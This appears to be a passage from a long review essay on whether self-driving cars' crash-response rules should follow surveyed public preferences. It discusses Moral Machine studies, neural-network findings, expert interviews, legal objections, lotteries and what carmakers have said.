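The list of options may also be incomplete. Suppose the car could scrape along a steel barrier, which would slow it down but probably injure the passenger. A respondent who chose between the two lanes has not said whether they would prefer the barrier. Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that a new option can also change the case for an old one. In their example, people judge that a car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. But the real tunnel is wide enough for the car to slide along the wall, at some risk of injuring the passenger and seriously injuring the nearest pedestrian.

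Szabo and Modgil assume that sliding may do more harm overall, so a utilitarian would still choose the fatal swerve. But they argue that because the car now has an acceptable alternative, the swerve has become supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. A formula fitted only to the original two options could still select the swerve.

Finally, a table that describes only the moment before impact leaves out how everyone got there. Suppose the elderly pair started to cross on green but walked slowly, and the light changed before they reached the other side. They are crossing on red, as in the original example, but have done nothing reckless. The car might have tracked them for long enough to record this. If a cyclist had instead forced them off the pavement before the car came round the corner, the car could not have recorded it.

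### What a neural network found

Of these losses, interactions are the easiest to study, because the evidence is already in the Moral Machine's data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, looked for them in 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They compared simple additive models with a neural network that could learn any combination of the same features. They trained each model on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest:

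| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same value | 57.1% |
| One value for humans, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate value for each type of character | 73.2% |
| The same, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The researchers then examined the dilemmas where the network did much better than the best additive model. In these two, the car is heading for the pregnant woman and for the girl:

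| | People | Additive model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a pregnant woman on red over a cat on green | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Spare a girl on red over an old woman on green | 66% | 36% | 68% |

The additive model subtracted points from the pregnant woman's side because she was crossing illegally, and again because the car had to swerve to save her. Together these penalties outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat, much as several dogs could outweigh a pedestrian in Ibrahim and colleagues' tree. Respondents apparently noticed when the choice was between a human and an animal, and they then gave the crossing signal and the swerve much less weight.

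Agrawal and colleagues gave the additive model this information by adding a yes-or-no feature for each of the Moral Machine's six types of comparison, such as humans against animals or old against young. The model's accuracy rose to 77.1%, almost as high as the network's.

In their follow-up, Agrawal and colleagues repeated the process several times on the larger set of 15.2 million decisions. They compared the additive model's predictions with the network's rather than with the raw answers, because the biggest surprises in the raw answers were often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents appeared to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. Only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans in 44 similar dilemmas, so the data for that dilemma were probably faulty. After four rounds, the additive model's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

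They then tested three of the patterns they had found in new experiments:

- **Criminals:** when the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people.
- **Children with adults:** when a child was crossing on red, participants tended to be less willing to spare the child's side if an adult was there too, even though the other side had also gained an adult. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected it.
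- **Benefit of the doubt:** where there was no signal, participants treated a man or an overweight person in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally. They gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt.

Adding these and other interactions improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so a simple additive score loses little on average. In some dilemmas, however, the interactions determine who dies. A car using the original additive model would hit the pregnant woman to save the cat, against the wishes of nearly four in five respondents.

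The experiments also show that more accurate predictions don't always make better rules. The pattern for children resembles a principle that many people would defend, that children are less responsible for breaking rules, while the pattern for overweight people looks like prejudice. Using both makes the network more accurate, so somebody has to judge which patterns a car should follow.

### What experts wanted to know

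The network could only find combinations of details that respondents had seen. To learn what else people consider relevant, researchers have to ask them. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts on self-driving cars, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing them. In one story, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers asked what the experts would want to know before programming the car, without offering a list of features. In the other story, a boulder falls in front of the car. The occupant dies if the car carries on, and someone on foot dies if it mounts the pavement instead.

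The interviewers then changed the details, for example by adding people, changing someone's age or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road. Thirteen experts kept both answers, 16 changed at least one, and 11 wavered without committing. The other six avoided the question.

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives, ten cited traffic rules, and ten cited who was responsible or who had accepted the risk. Eight of them would not change their answer to the boulder story whatever details the interviewers added, because the occupant had chosen to travel in the car and the pedestrian had not agreed to the risk. One applied this reasoning even to children in the car, since their parents had accepted the risk for them. The Moral Machine recorded who was a passenger, so a rule based on its data could favour pedestrians, but the rule could not distinguish passengers who chose the trip from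 those who had no choice.

Some experts reached familiar conclusions through unexpected reasoning. One thought a car should steer away from a group partly because a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's. In most dilemmas this gives the same answer as counting lives, but the answers could differ if the group were sitting at a bus stop and the single pedestrian were running. A model that learns only from people's choices can't distinguish these reasons unless people are asked about such a case.

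Milford and colleagues also conclude that many experts who wanted to save more lives were thinking about harm to the community, not just the number of deaths. The evidence for this is weaker. Some of it consists of remarks about having the "least impact possible", which could equally refer to the number of deaths. A few experts did say that a person's value to society should matter. One asked whether anyone would miss the victim. A car could not find this out, and most of Bigman and Gray's respondents would probably not want it to consider this.

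The interviews show which considerations experts raise, but not how strongly they hold them, because each expert faced different follow-up questions. The interviewers were also trying to change people's minds, so the number who changed or wavered is probably higher than in an ordinary survey.

### The agent, the deed and the consequence

Another group of researchers has tried to measure some of the missing considerations by varying them systematically. They use the *Agent-Deed-Consequence model*, in which people judge conduct by the character and intentions of the person acting, what the person does and what results. NC State's *Ditching the trolley problem* (2023) describes an early stage of the work, in which the researchers built seven ordinary driving scenes in virtual reality. In one, a parent must decide whether to violate a traffic signal to get a child to school on time.

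*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) tested written versions of two such scenes on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In the school scene, the parent was caring or abusive, stopped at a yellow light or sped up, and arrived on time or had a minor accident. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's conduct was.

All three components affected the ratings. Obeying the rules made the biggest difference, at 2.73 points. The components also interacted:

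| | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of bad character | 3.40 | 4.16 |
| Driver of good character | 5.09 | 7.17 |

A good outcome raised the rating by 2.08 points for a good driver but only 0.76 for a bad one. An additive score cannot reproduce this difference because it gives a good outcome the same value for both drivers.

A newer study makes it harder to say how much each component counts. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, gave 457 professional ethicists slightly adapted versions of the same two scenes, either as text or as video. The table shows how many points a good driver, a legal manoeuvre or a good outcome added to the rating:

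| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the rules | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| Good outcome | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Readers rated drivers who broke the rules more favourably than those who obeyed them, while viewers did the opposite. The researchers did not expect this and have no firm explanation. In a second experiment, 146 students watched clips on a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect on their personal ratings (3.27 points), followed by obeying the rules (0.88) and the outcome (0.73).

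For ordinary driving, the weights depend heavily on how researchers present the scene. Judging by the videos, an engineer who took the weight for obeying the rules from the text version would even get its sign wrong. Sütfeld and Ehinger's comparison of text and virtual reality found much more stable answers, but it used dilemmas in which someone had to be hit.

The effect of character is the most consistent result, but it may reveal little about crashes. The scenes portrayed drivers as extremely good or bad, which Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge may have exaggerated the effect. Participants also judged human drivers rather than choosing whom a car should hit. A self-driving car has no character in the ordinary sense, though the researchers suggest its driving style, such as how hard it brakes or whether it gives way, could make it seem considerate or aggressive.

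Another problem with using these ratings to program a car is that participants knew how each story ended. People often judge a risky decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that a car has to choose before anyone knows the outcome, so they say future studies should describe the risk of a collision instead.

### Cases that the Moral Machine left out

Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that the omissions distort the overall picture of what people value. In their view, the Moral Machine shows people only cases that make saving the most lives look right, and other well-known cases would lead them to a different conclusion. They give three examples:

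- **Large man:** you can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a large man in front of it. Most people think this is wrong.
- **Children:** a trolley is about to kill five strangers, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill your own four children. Most people think you may leave it alone.
- **Seatbelt:** a self-driving car can't stop and must hit one of two other cars. The passenger in one is wearing a seatbelt, and the passenger in the other isn't.

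The seatbelt case raises the same problem as Goodall's two motorcyclists, because a car that minimises expected deaths would hit the passenger who is wearing a seatbelt. Furey and Hill think this is immoral.

Furey and Hill conclude that programming a car morally means considering how it saves lives, whose lives it saves and whether it encourages recklessness. If so, the conflict between the cars people consider moral and the cars they would buy is an illusion that the Moral Machine helped to create. They also complain that the Moral Machine's pictures were ambiguous. Some of one author's relatives took a figure with a medical symbol for a doctor, while others took it for a patient.

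The argument shows that the Moral Machine's results can't be extended to every case. Its scenarios had no seatbelts or helmets, and every death was certain, so they couldn't represent one person being more likely to survive than another. In the seatbelt case, a rule built from those results could use only features such as age and the number of people.

Furey and Hill's broader conclusion is weaker. The Moral Machine did vary age, legality and status, and respondents often departed from simply saving the most lives. The large man case has no obvious equivalent for a car choosing between lanes, because the car doesn't use anyone's body to stop a threat to others. The case of the four children depends on a parent's duties, which a manufacturer doesn't share. Bonnefon's surveys, some of which put a family member in the car, are direct evidence of the conflict that Furey and Hill consider illusory.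 They offer no survey of their own about cars.

One objection to Furey and Hill's criticism is that the Moral Machine was only meant to start a discussion. They respond by pointing to the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from its data. This is a fair answer, because leaving out seatbelts does little harm in a public discussion, where anyone can bring them up, but a car running the voting system could only use the features included in that system.

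### Does every simplification need fixing?

Defenders of simple dilemmas reply that researchers discover causes by leaving details out. If the Moral Machine had shown a faulty signal, a parent and a seatbelt together, nobody could have told which one changed an answer. Keeling defends trolley cases this way, and the experiment on children supports the argument. Agrawal and colleagues learned how an adult's presence affects judgements by adding one adult to each side and keeping everything else the same.

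An effect isolated in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, the penalty people impose on adults who cross on red is too harsh for a child who is alone. Isolating features is a good way to measure them, but a car's crash decisions must account for how features combine, which experiments on single features won't show.

Every rule leaves out some detail, but that doesn't make any particular omission acceptable. It would be unfair to compare a car's rule with the verdict of someone who has all the facts and unlimited time. A human driver with a second to react can't consider who had right of way or whether the signal was broken, and participants in Sütfeld's driving simulation sometimes hit the only obstacle on the road. However, engineers have months to notice an omission, and their rule will repeat it across a whole fleet.

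### What does another feature cost?

Engineers can add a missing detail if it matters. In the running example, recording whether the signal works and whether the people started to cross on green would quadruple the possible descriptions of each lane, so the two lanes would have 14,400 combinations instead of 900. At 100 answers per combination, engineers would need 1.44 million answers instead of 90,000.

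An additive score has only one weight per feature, so it needs far fewer answers, but it ignores interactions between features. Including every interaction is impractical because the 42 inputs that describe a Moral Machine dilemma form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three. A neural network can search for the few combinations that matter, but in Agrawal and colleagues' tests it outperformed the simple models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions. Gros and colleagues had about 2,100. The Moral Machine has plenty of data, but none on features it didn't record, so adding a feature requires a new survey. The car's sensors would also have to detect that feature.

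More features also make a rule harder to inspect. Agrawal and colleagues' final model predicts as well as the network, and anyone can read its weights. But to work out what it would do in a given case, an inspector has to find every term that applies and add them up. Furey and Hill recommend an "ugly disjunctive rule", a long list of conditions and exceptions, but admit that they are not computer scientists. One of Milford's experts, who wanted cars to stay between the white lines, objected that programmers who started listing exceptions could not list them all. Goodall raised much the same problem with written rules in 2014.

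Szabo and Modgil propose a different remedy, which is to change the weights of moral theories to suit the circumstances. If the software can't reliably predict what a manoeuvre will lead to, a theory that judges actions by their consequences should count for less. They show that this can have a strange result. Suppose one theory scores manoeuvres by their consequences and another by whether they follow moral rules:

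| | Steer left | Steer right |
|---|---|---|
| Score for consequences | 10 | 9 |
| Score for following rules | 2 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 6 | 5 |
| Total if consequences count for 10% on the left only | 2.8 | 5 |

Steering left is better under both theories, and with equal weights the car does so. If the consequences of steering left are hard to predict and the software reduces their weight for that option alone, the car steers right, which is worse under both theories. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. They think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context and is not necessarily a fault.

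A manufacturer would find that hard to explain after a crash. A simpler way to handle uncertain consequences is to keep the weights fixed and lower a manoeuvre's score under each theory when its results are doubtful. The car would then never choose a manoeuvre that ranked below another under every theory.

### Detecting conflicts and handing them over

Engineers could instead keep the rule simple and have the car detect situations the rule can't handle. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose a design of this kind in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*. They define a conflict as a situation in which no available option satisfies all the relevant goals or values. For each setting, designers specify which goals the car may trade against one another and when it must hand the decision to someone else.

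In one example, a car on a motorway may decide how to balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow. The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20% longer than usual. If the car is at least 85% confident that the journey will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is at least 70% confident that it will have to leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

The design also helps engineers discover missing features. Suppose a cyclist complains that a car passed too close, although it kept a legal distance. Engineers may not be able to explain the complaint from speed and distance alone, but if the car also logged the state of the road, they might find that it had splashed the cyclist. They could then improve the car's sensors to detect puddles, forbid close passes, or give less weight to saving time. Engineers therefore don't have to list every relevant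 detail in advance, but somebody still has to decide what the car logs, and they can't later recover details it didn't record.

The approach is much less useful once a crash is unavoidable. As Goodall pointed out, there is rarely time to hand control to a driver, and a remote operator would hardly be faster. Rakow and colleagues recognise that a handover can fail, so their car estimates the last moment an answer would still help and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives. In the running example, the car would almost certainly use the fallback. Its designers would have had to choose that manoeuvre using some list of features, so it can lose the same details as any other crash-response rule.

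## Should stated preferences decide what the car does?

Even if engineers solved all these problems and a car could do exactly what most people would want in any crash, it would still be an open question whether it should. Most people might be wrong, or a majority might have no right to decide which road users a car puts at risk.

### The case for following the public

The Moral Machine team's best-known argument is that self-driving cars may become much safer than human drivers, but can save lives only if people accept and use them. In a passage Nyholm quotes, Awad and colleagues write that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, their work would be "useless if citizens were to disagree" and refuse the cars.

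This is a good reason to avoid rules that people find intolerable, but a weaker reason to adopt the rule they consider most moral. Bonnefon's respondents thought that cars should minimise deaths, yet they preferred to buy cars that protected their passengers. If only adoption mattered, manufacturers should build cars that protect their passengers. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) also notes that consumers may be more willing to buy a car that always puts its passengers first. Pedestrians don't have this influence, because they face the risk whether or not they buy a car.

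The democratic argument does include pedestrians. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair make it in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*. They argue that dividing risk among road users is a question of justice, which a broad public debate should settle. Philosophers would help by formulating principles, explaining their implications and criticising them. Paulo and Kirchmair think the majority can be wrong, but they also doubt that theorists can find the answer on their own.

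Some researchers, such as Noothigattu and colleagues (quoted in LaCroix's 2022 *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*), propose combining people's surveyed opinions because philosophers have not agreed on principles to check a decision against. Philosophers do dispute whether a car may swerve into one person to save five, but no major moral theory supports preferring an executive to a homeless person simply because of their status. Combining opinions also requires moral choices, such as whether to average the weights people give to different factors or hold a vote on each dilemma.

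### Informing regulators or programming cars

None of these arguments requires cars to follow survey results directly. A regulator could instead use the results to learn what the public would object to, and then write the rules. LaCroix reports that Awad called the Moral Machine's original purpose purely descriptive. But Awad and two other team members also helped design Noothigattu's voting system, which would turn the same data into decisions.

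The difference matters when people have a preference that nobody should act on. According to Hölzer, Bonnefon has explained that the Moral Machine included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to set policy. A regulator can see that respondents favoured executives over homeless people and reject that preference. The voting system has no step for rejecting it, and its features include the number of homeless people in each group, so it would act on the preference whenever the car could recognise homeless people.

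In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee argues that polls can inform regulation but cannot determine it, and that engineers and ethicists should still not make the important decisions alone.

### Does agreement make a decision right?

LaCroix objects to how researchers test such rules. A benchmark is a set of test cases and a way of scoring performance on them. An image classifier's score of 85% is meaningful because each test picture has a correct label. Some researchers test moral decisions the same way, using survey answers as the labels. The score then measures agreement with public opinion, but LaCroix argues that researchers often mistake it for a measure of how ethical the system is.

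The "correctness" figures for Ibrahim and colleagues' scored tree, which measure agreement with a ranking taken from the Moral Machine, make this mistake easy. For example, in dilemmas that differ only in social status, a rule that always spared the executive would match 60% to 75% of Moral Machine answers, depending on the country, while a coin toss would match 50%. The first rule would therefore count as more ethical on this benchmark, even though people most often set the slider for status to equal treatment.

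LaCroix also thinks that dilemmas are unsuitable as tests. Philosophers use them to investigate why judgements change from case to case, such as why most people would divert a trolley but not push a large man in front of it. They conclude only that if you share these judgements, a particular principle may explain why. Dilemmas have no right answer by design, so using them to check a machine's ethics is a category mistake unless somebody has already established which moral theory is correct.

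Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the case of a bystander at the switch famous, originally thought the bystander was permitted to divert the trolley, but Hölzer notes that she later abandoned this view. In one study Hölzer cites, about 90% of people accepted diverting it, so a benchmark based on their answers would count Thomson's later view as an error, whatever her reasons.

LaCroix is right that agreement on an answer doesn't make it right, but goes too far in denying that any of these cases has a right answer. Nobody needs a complete moral theory to say that a car should hit a cat rather than a pregnant woman. Agrawal and colleagues' additive model got that case wrong, so easy cases can expose a bad rule even if they can't prove that another rule is good.

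LaCroix accepts that survey data may be the closest available measure of ethical behaviour for anti-realists, philosophers who deny that there are objective moral facts. On that view, the complaint is that researchers present social acceptability as something more. Calling the score "agreement with respondents" would remove much of the problem. Without that label, a manufacturer could advertise a car as ethical because it performed well on trolley cases.

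The objection also does not refute the democratic argument. An elected government has authority because of how people chose it, whether or not they chose well. But that argument works only if the procedure is fair, and the Moral Machine was not designed as a fair procedure. Its visitors were self-selected and did not debate the options before choosing.

### One crash or a policy

Visitors to the Moral Machine judge one crash at a time, but a manufacturer installs the same rule in every car. Jaques therefore argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the experiment's question is the wrong one, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", and that people should ask what kind of world a rule would create.

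Jaques argues that a policy of sparing babies rather than elderly people would drive elderly people out of public places, even though the choice might seem reasonable in a single crash. Children could safely run around a supermarket car park while cars swerved into pensioners to avoid them. Similarly, if cars always mounted the pavement to avoid people in the road, everyone would have a reason to walk in the road. A rule that targeted people who cross illegally would in effect punish jaywalking with death.

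The car park example exaggerates the danger, because a car moving at walking pace can nearly always stop and so would rarely need a crash-response rule. Suppose a country has ten million elderly people and 20 crashes a year in which a car must kill either a child or an elderly person. Choosing at random would kill ten elderly people a year on average, and always sparing the child would kill 20. A rule to spare the child would therefore raise each elderly person's annual risk of death by one in a million, which would hardly keep anyone at home, but it would still be an official statement that their lives count for less.

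Jaques' objection is stronger against rules that affect ordinary driving. If every car gave children more room at the expense of elderly people, each pass would add only a tiny risk, but elderly people would bear it every time. A defender might reply that age differs from sex or race because everyone who grows old was once young and benefited from the rule. But people who were already old when the rule was introduced would never have benefited from it.

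The comparison with the death penalty is less convincing. Jaques points out that nobody deserves to die for a minor infraction. But when someone will die whatever the car does, one can think the person who created the danger should bear more of the risk without thinking they deserve to die. Kamm and Kauppinen hold such a view. It does not support hitting a jaywalker when the car could damage a parked van instead.

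Even when Bigman and Gray asked about policies, most respondents favoured women over men unless equal treatment was an option. Asking about policies is therefore not enough if the options are too narrow.

Jaques wants to widen the options further, to include guardrails, better-placed crossings and clear sightlines. Nyholm describes a similar response from the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to choose between rescuing five people and rescuing one with a single lifeboat. She said the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Better roads would probably save more lives than any crash-response rule, but some unavoidable crashes would remain, and the software would still do something in them.

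### Training for the whole trip

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, object to programming a car with the verdict from a trolley case. They accept that such cases can support a general principle, such as saving as many lives as possible. But that principle can lead to different decisions when applied to the design of a car than when applied to a single crash.

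Basl and Behrends base their argument on machine learning, in which a car learns from examples. Developers choose how many of these examples show unavoidable crashes. In their thought experiment, two programmers both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants half the examples to be crash scenarios. The other wants none, because such crashes are rare and training for them might make the car worse at ordinary driving.

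These invented numbers show how the second programmer could be right:

| Training examples | Unavoidable crashes per year | Average deaths per crash | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half crash scenarios | 150 | 1.5 | 225 |
| Ordinary driving only | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |

Cars trained only on ordinary driving handle each crash worse and sometimes hit five people to avoid one, but they crash less often and kill fewer people overall. Someone who learned from the trolley case that it is better to save more lives should choose this design.

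Basl and Behrends don't rely on the more familiar objection that the outcomes in trolley cases are certain. They point out that a researcher could write a case in which the switch has an 80% chance of working. Krügel's experiments did something similar.

The argument relies on a trade-off between training for crashes and training for ordinary driving. An engineer might avoid this trade-off by putting the crash-response rule in a separate layer that acts only when the planner finds no safe path. The layer could still do harm, for instance if a false sensor reading made the car swerve when it could have carried on. Its designers would therefore have to compare total deaths with and without it, the kind of comparison Basl and Behrends recommend.

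### Rights and the courts

Nyholm summarises the philosopher John Harris's two objections to the Moral Machine. The first is that society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. The second is that a car should not single people out as if it were entitled to punish them or condemn them to death.

Harris's first point rules out using a survey as a substitute for deliberation, but a parliament could consider survey results while it deliberated. The second point is stronger against some rules than others. Choosing to hit someone because of a past conviction looks like punishment, but steering away from the larger group does not, since the car would do the same whoever was in the group.

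Human rights law offers a more specific objection. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. It permits the state to use deadly force only for a few purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence, and favouring the young is not one of them. Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds such as sex, race, birth "or other status". A rule that made the car always hit the older person would give older people less protection because of their age.

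If an older person would otherwise have a 50% chance of survival, the rule would cut it to zero. The actual chance without the rule might depend on who happened to be in the car's path. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the rule would direct the harm at one group every time, whereas bad luck of this kind can affect anyone. The Convention binds governments rather than manufacturers, so the argument applies most directly to a state that required or approved such a rule.

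This objection applies much less to saving the larger number of people, because doing so doesn't rank one kind of person above another. German ethical guidelines make a similar distinction. A ban on discrimination therefore leaves most of the argument about numbers, fault and passengers unresolved.

Survey results may also be a poor defence in court. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, and British judges traditionally picture this person as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus, an ordinary London bus. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency* (2014), the UK Supreme Court explained that evidence from actual passengers would be irrelevant because the court itself applies the standard. The case concerned a public contract, but its reasoning suggests that a manufacturer couldn't prove its rule reasonable by showing that most people preferred it.

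Parliament could pass a law approving the rule, which might protect the manufacturer but leave victims with nobody to sue. Parliament could avoid this by making manufacturers pay for the harm whatever rule the car followed, but that would not settle whom the car should hit.

### Should a machine decide at all?

Hubert Etienne, a French philosopher of AI, rejects this approach entirely. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* warns that computational social choice, which uses software to combine people's preferences into decisions, is a great danger to democracies. Rigley (2022) summarises its reasons. People reach moral conclusions by reasoning and debating, and they have a right to their own opinions. Adding up quick, uninformed reactions does not produce shared knowledge. A machine is also not a moral agent, so letting it decide breaks the chain of responsibility. Etienne would leave ethical decisions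 to human drivers.

The point about uninformed reactions could equally support better surveys, in which people hear and discuss arguments before they answer. Leaving the decision to a driver is harder, because a driverless taxi has no driver and drivers of other cars would rarely have time to reason or debate. Programming the decision in advance at least gives people time to do both.

Responsibility can also still be traced to people, because people wrote the software and a company chose to release it, though holding them to account may be difficult. Nyholm recounts that Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus in 2016. Tesla denied responsibility for a fatal crash that year in a car with its Autopilot system on. Uber offered a financial settlement to the family of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by one of its test cars in 2018. Many commentators thought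 that Tesla and Uber had escaped proper legal responsibility. These cases support Etienne's worry, but they suggest a need for clearer liability rather than a return to human drivers.

Etienne also argues that self-driving cars would not strictly save more people, because they would kill different people than human drivers would have. Rigley finds this part of the paper less compelling. If annual deaths fell from 100 to 10, 90 fewer people would die each year, even if all ten victims would have been safe among human drivers.

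### Excluding personal traits

If some preferences are discriminatory, the simplest remedy is to leave them out. Rafiee's survey didn't ask people to choose who to save by age or sex, on the grounds that these are as arbitrary as race. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents would agree about sex, but the evidence on age is mixed, and a survey that leaves age out can't show whether the public accepts excluding it.

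Excluding a trait from the rule also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Hölzer explains that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A car could therefore hit more children than adults even if its rule ignored age. To find and reduce such differences, developers would have to label people by group in the training data and measure the car's performance for each group.

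Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably recognise age, sex or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. Excluding these traits from the rule would make little practical difference, and even a rule about numbers might be harder to follow than its supporters assume.

### Filtering preferences by principle

Paulo and Kirchmair favour a method that gives weight to both surveys and moral theory. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane call it *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*. Researchers first "launder" the public's preferences by correcting for bias and poor survey design, for instance by offering equal treatment as an option. They then compare the remaining preferences with moral theories that have survived long criticism. A policy is better supported the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits the theories.

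Applied to the surveys described earlier, the method might give these results:

| Policy | Preferences after laundering | Moral theories |
|---|---|---|
| Favour women over men | Against | No major theory in favour |
| Save the larger group | Probably in favour | Utilitarianism in favour, others divided |
| Favour children over the elderly | Unclear | Divided |

It easily rules out the first policy and gives some support to the second. It doesn't settle the third, because neither public opinion nor the theories are clear on it. Hölzer's main criticism is that Paulo and Kirchmair barely explain how to weigh preferences against theories. This matters because a strict enough filter would leave the survey with no influence.

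The evidence for the middle row is also weaker than it looks. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted to save more lives and 17.9% preferred equal treatment, but Hölzer reads the supplementary data for the second study as showing the reverse. Hölzer's reading would conflict with Bigman and Gray's main results, in which people preferred equal treatment except when they could save more lives. The Moral Machine's sliders and the driving experiments also suggest that people care about numbers, so the evidence for a preference for saving more lives doesn't depend on the disputed figure alone.

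### Choosing at random

Rafiee's 2025 survey offered Australians another option, the *objective decision system*, in which the car would identify every morally justifiable outcome and choose one at random. Németh's lottery used the same idea, but Rafiee asked the public about it.

Rafiee argues that a lottery is impartial and hard to manipulate. If pedestrians knew that cars always favoured them, some would become careless, and criminals could stop a car by stepping in front of it. The survey paper also draws on criminal law, under which a father who can save only one of his two drowning children does nothing unlawful by choosing either. Suppose a car must similarly choose between hitting a pedestrian and braking, which would make the motorcyclist behind crash into it. If the law permits either option, it should also permit choosing between them at random.

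Respondents considered six dilemmas, each with a note on the legal position. Random choice was the most popular answer in five. In the exception, a pallet had fallen from a truck. The car could hit the pallet and kill the passenger, swerve into a motorcyclist without a helmet and kill him, or swerve into a fully protected motorcyclist who would be badly injured but survive. Most respondents chose to hit the protected motorcyclist. Goodall considered a similar choice between motorcyclists unfair, but here it also avoided a certain death.

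The result is weaker evidence for lotteries than it seems. Rafiee left out the detailed statistics for lack of space, so the paper shows which answer ranked first but not by how much. The random option was also described as considering only "justified" outcomes, which makes it sound better than the others. Awad and colleagues made the same complaint about Bigman and Gray's phrase "treat equally".

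Rafiee's policy gives the lottery a smaller role than respondents did. The car first prefers injury to death, then directs harm towards whoever created the danger, and then avoids actively killing anyone. It chooses at random only if these principles fail or it has no time to apply them. When Rafiee applies the policy to the six dilemmas, the principles settle all of them, so the car never uses the lottery, which won five of the six among respondents.

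Jaques also suggests that once designers have done everything they can to prevent such crashes, the right rule may involve chance, because it seems unfair to fix the winners and losers in advance. But an even lottery ignores how many people are in each group. In the running example, it would kill 1.5 people on average, compared with one if the car always hit the child. A weighted lottery could give each group a chance of being saved in proportion to its size. The elderly pair would then survive two times in three, and the average would fall to 1.33 deaths. Unlike a rule that always saved the larger group, this would still give the child a chance of surviving.

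Both lotteries make the car less predictable. That may discourage people from exploiting the car, but it also makes it harder for everyone nearby to get out of the way. Hölzer prefers a fixed default in which the car brakes instead of swerving. Meder's participants also thought braking in the lane was a reasonable default. A car that follows this default would sometimes kill a larger group that it could have saved by swerving. How many more people would die depends on how often a car could identify such a case and swerve accurately enough.

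## Do carmakers or laws use such rules?

There is no public evidence that any carmaker uses a crash-response rule built from people's stated preferences. Carmakers publish almost nothing about how their software behaves in an unavoidable crash. nuTonomy's rulebook is an exception, but its developers chose the order of priorities themselves. Most other public information comes from remarks to journalists, many of them about ten years old. Legislators have been more explicit, and European law now forbids crash rules based on several of the preferences that the Moral Machine measured.

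### What companies have said

Sebastian Thrun, who founded the research laboratory Google X, described a simple rule in 2014. If one of Google's cars couldn't avoid a collision, "it would go for the smaller thing", as Ethics Alarms' *Self-Driving Car Ethics* (2017) quotes him. A car can measure size easily, and hitting something small usually protects its passengers. But the philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out that the smaller thing could be a baby stroller.

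In March 2016, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's car project, described a different order of priority to the Los Angeles Times. The cars would "try hardest to avoid hitting unprotected road users", meaning cyclists and pedestrians, then other moving things, and presumably stationary objects last. If a car had to hit either a pedestrian or a parked van, it would hit the pedestrian under Thrun's rule and the van under Urmson's. Google may have changed its plans by then, or Thrun may have been thinking only of objects. Urmson's order doesn't settle the running example, because everyone at risk in it is a pedestrian.

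Google's patents are first-hand documents, although a patent doesn't show that the company used the invention. One from July 2014, reproduced on USPTO.report, describes software that assesses whether a car should change lanes to get a better view of a traffic light. The software estimates the value of the information the car would gain from the new position and subtracts a "risk cost" for what might go wrong there. In the patent's example, the chance of hitting a pedestrian is 0.1% in the lane nearest the kerb and 0.07% in the one nearest the middle of the road.

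The patent also scores the severity of each mishap. road.cc reports 5,000 for a collision with a truck, 20,000 for a head-on crash and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian. Multiplying the pedestrian score by the probabilities above gives a risk of 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 points in the kerb lane and 70 in the middle lane. Moving towards the kerb adds 30 points, so the car should do it only if the better view is worth more than that. This is Goodall's formula with severities chosen by an engineer rather than the public. However, the numbers are only illustrative, and the invention is for ordinary driving, when the car still has time to look around.

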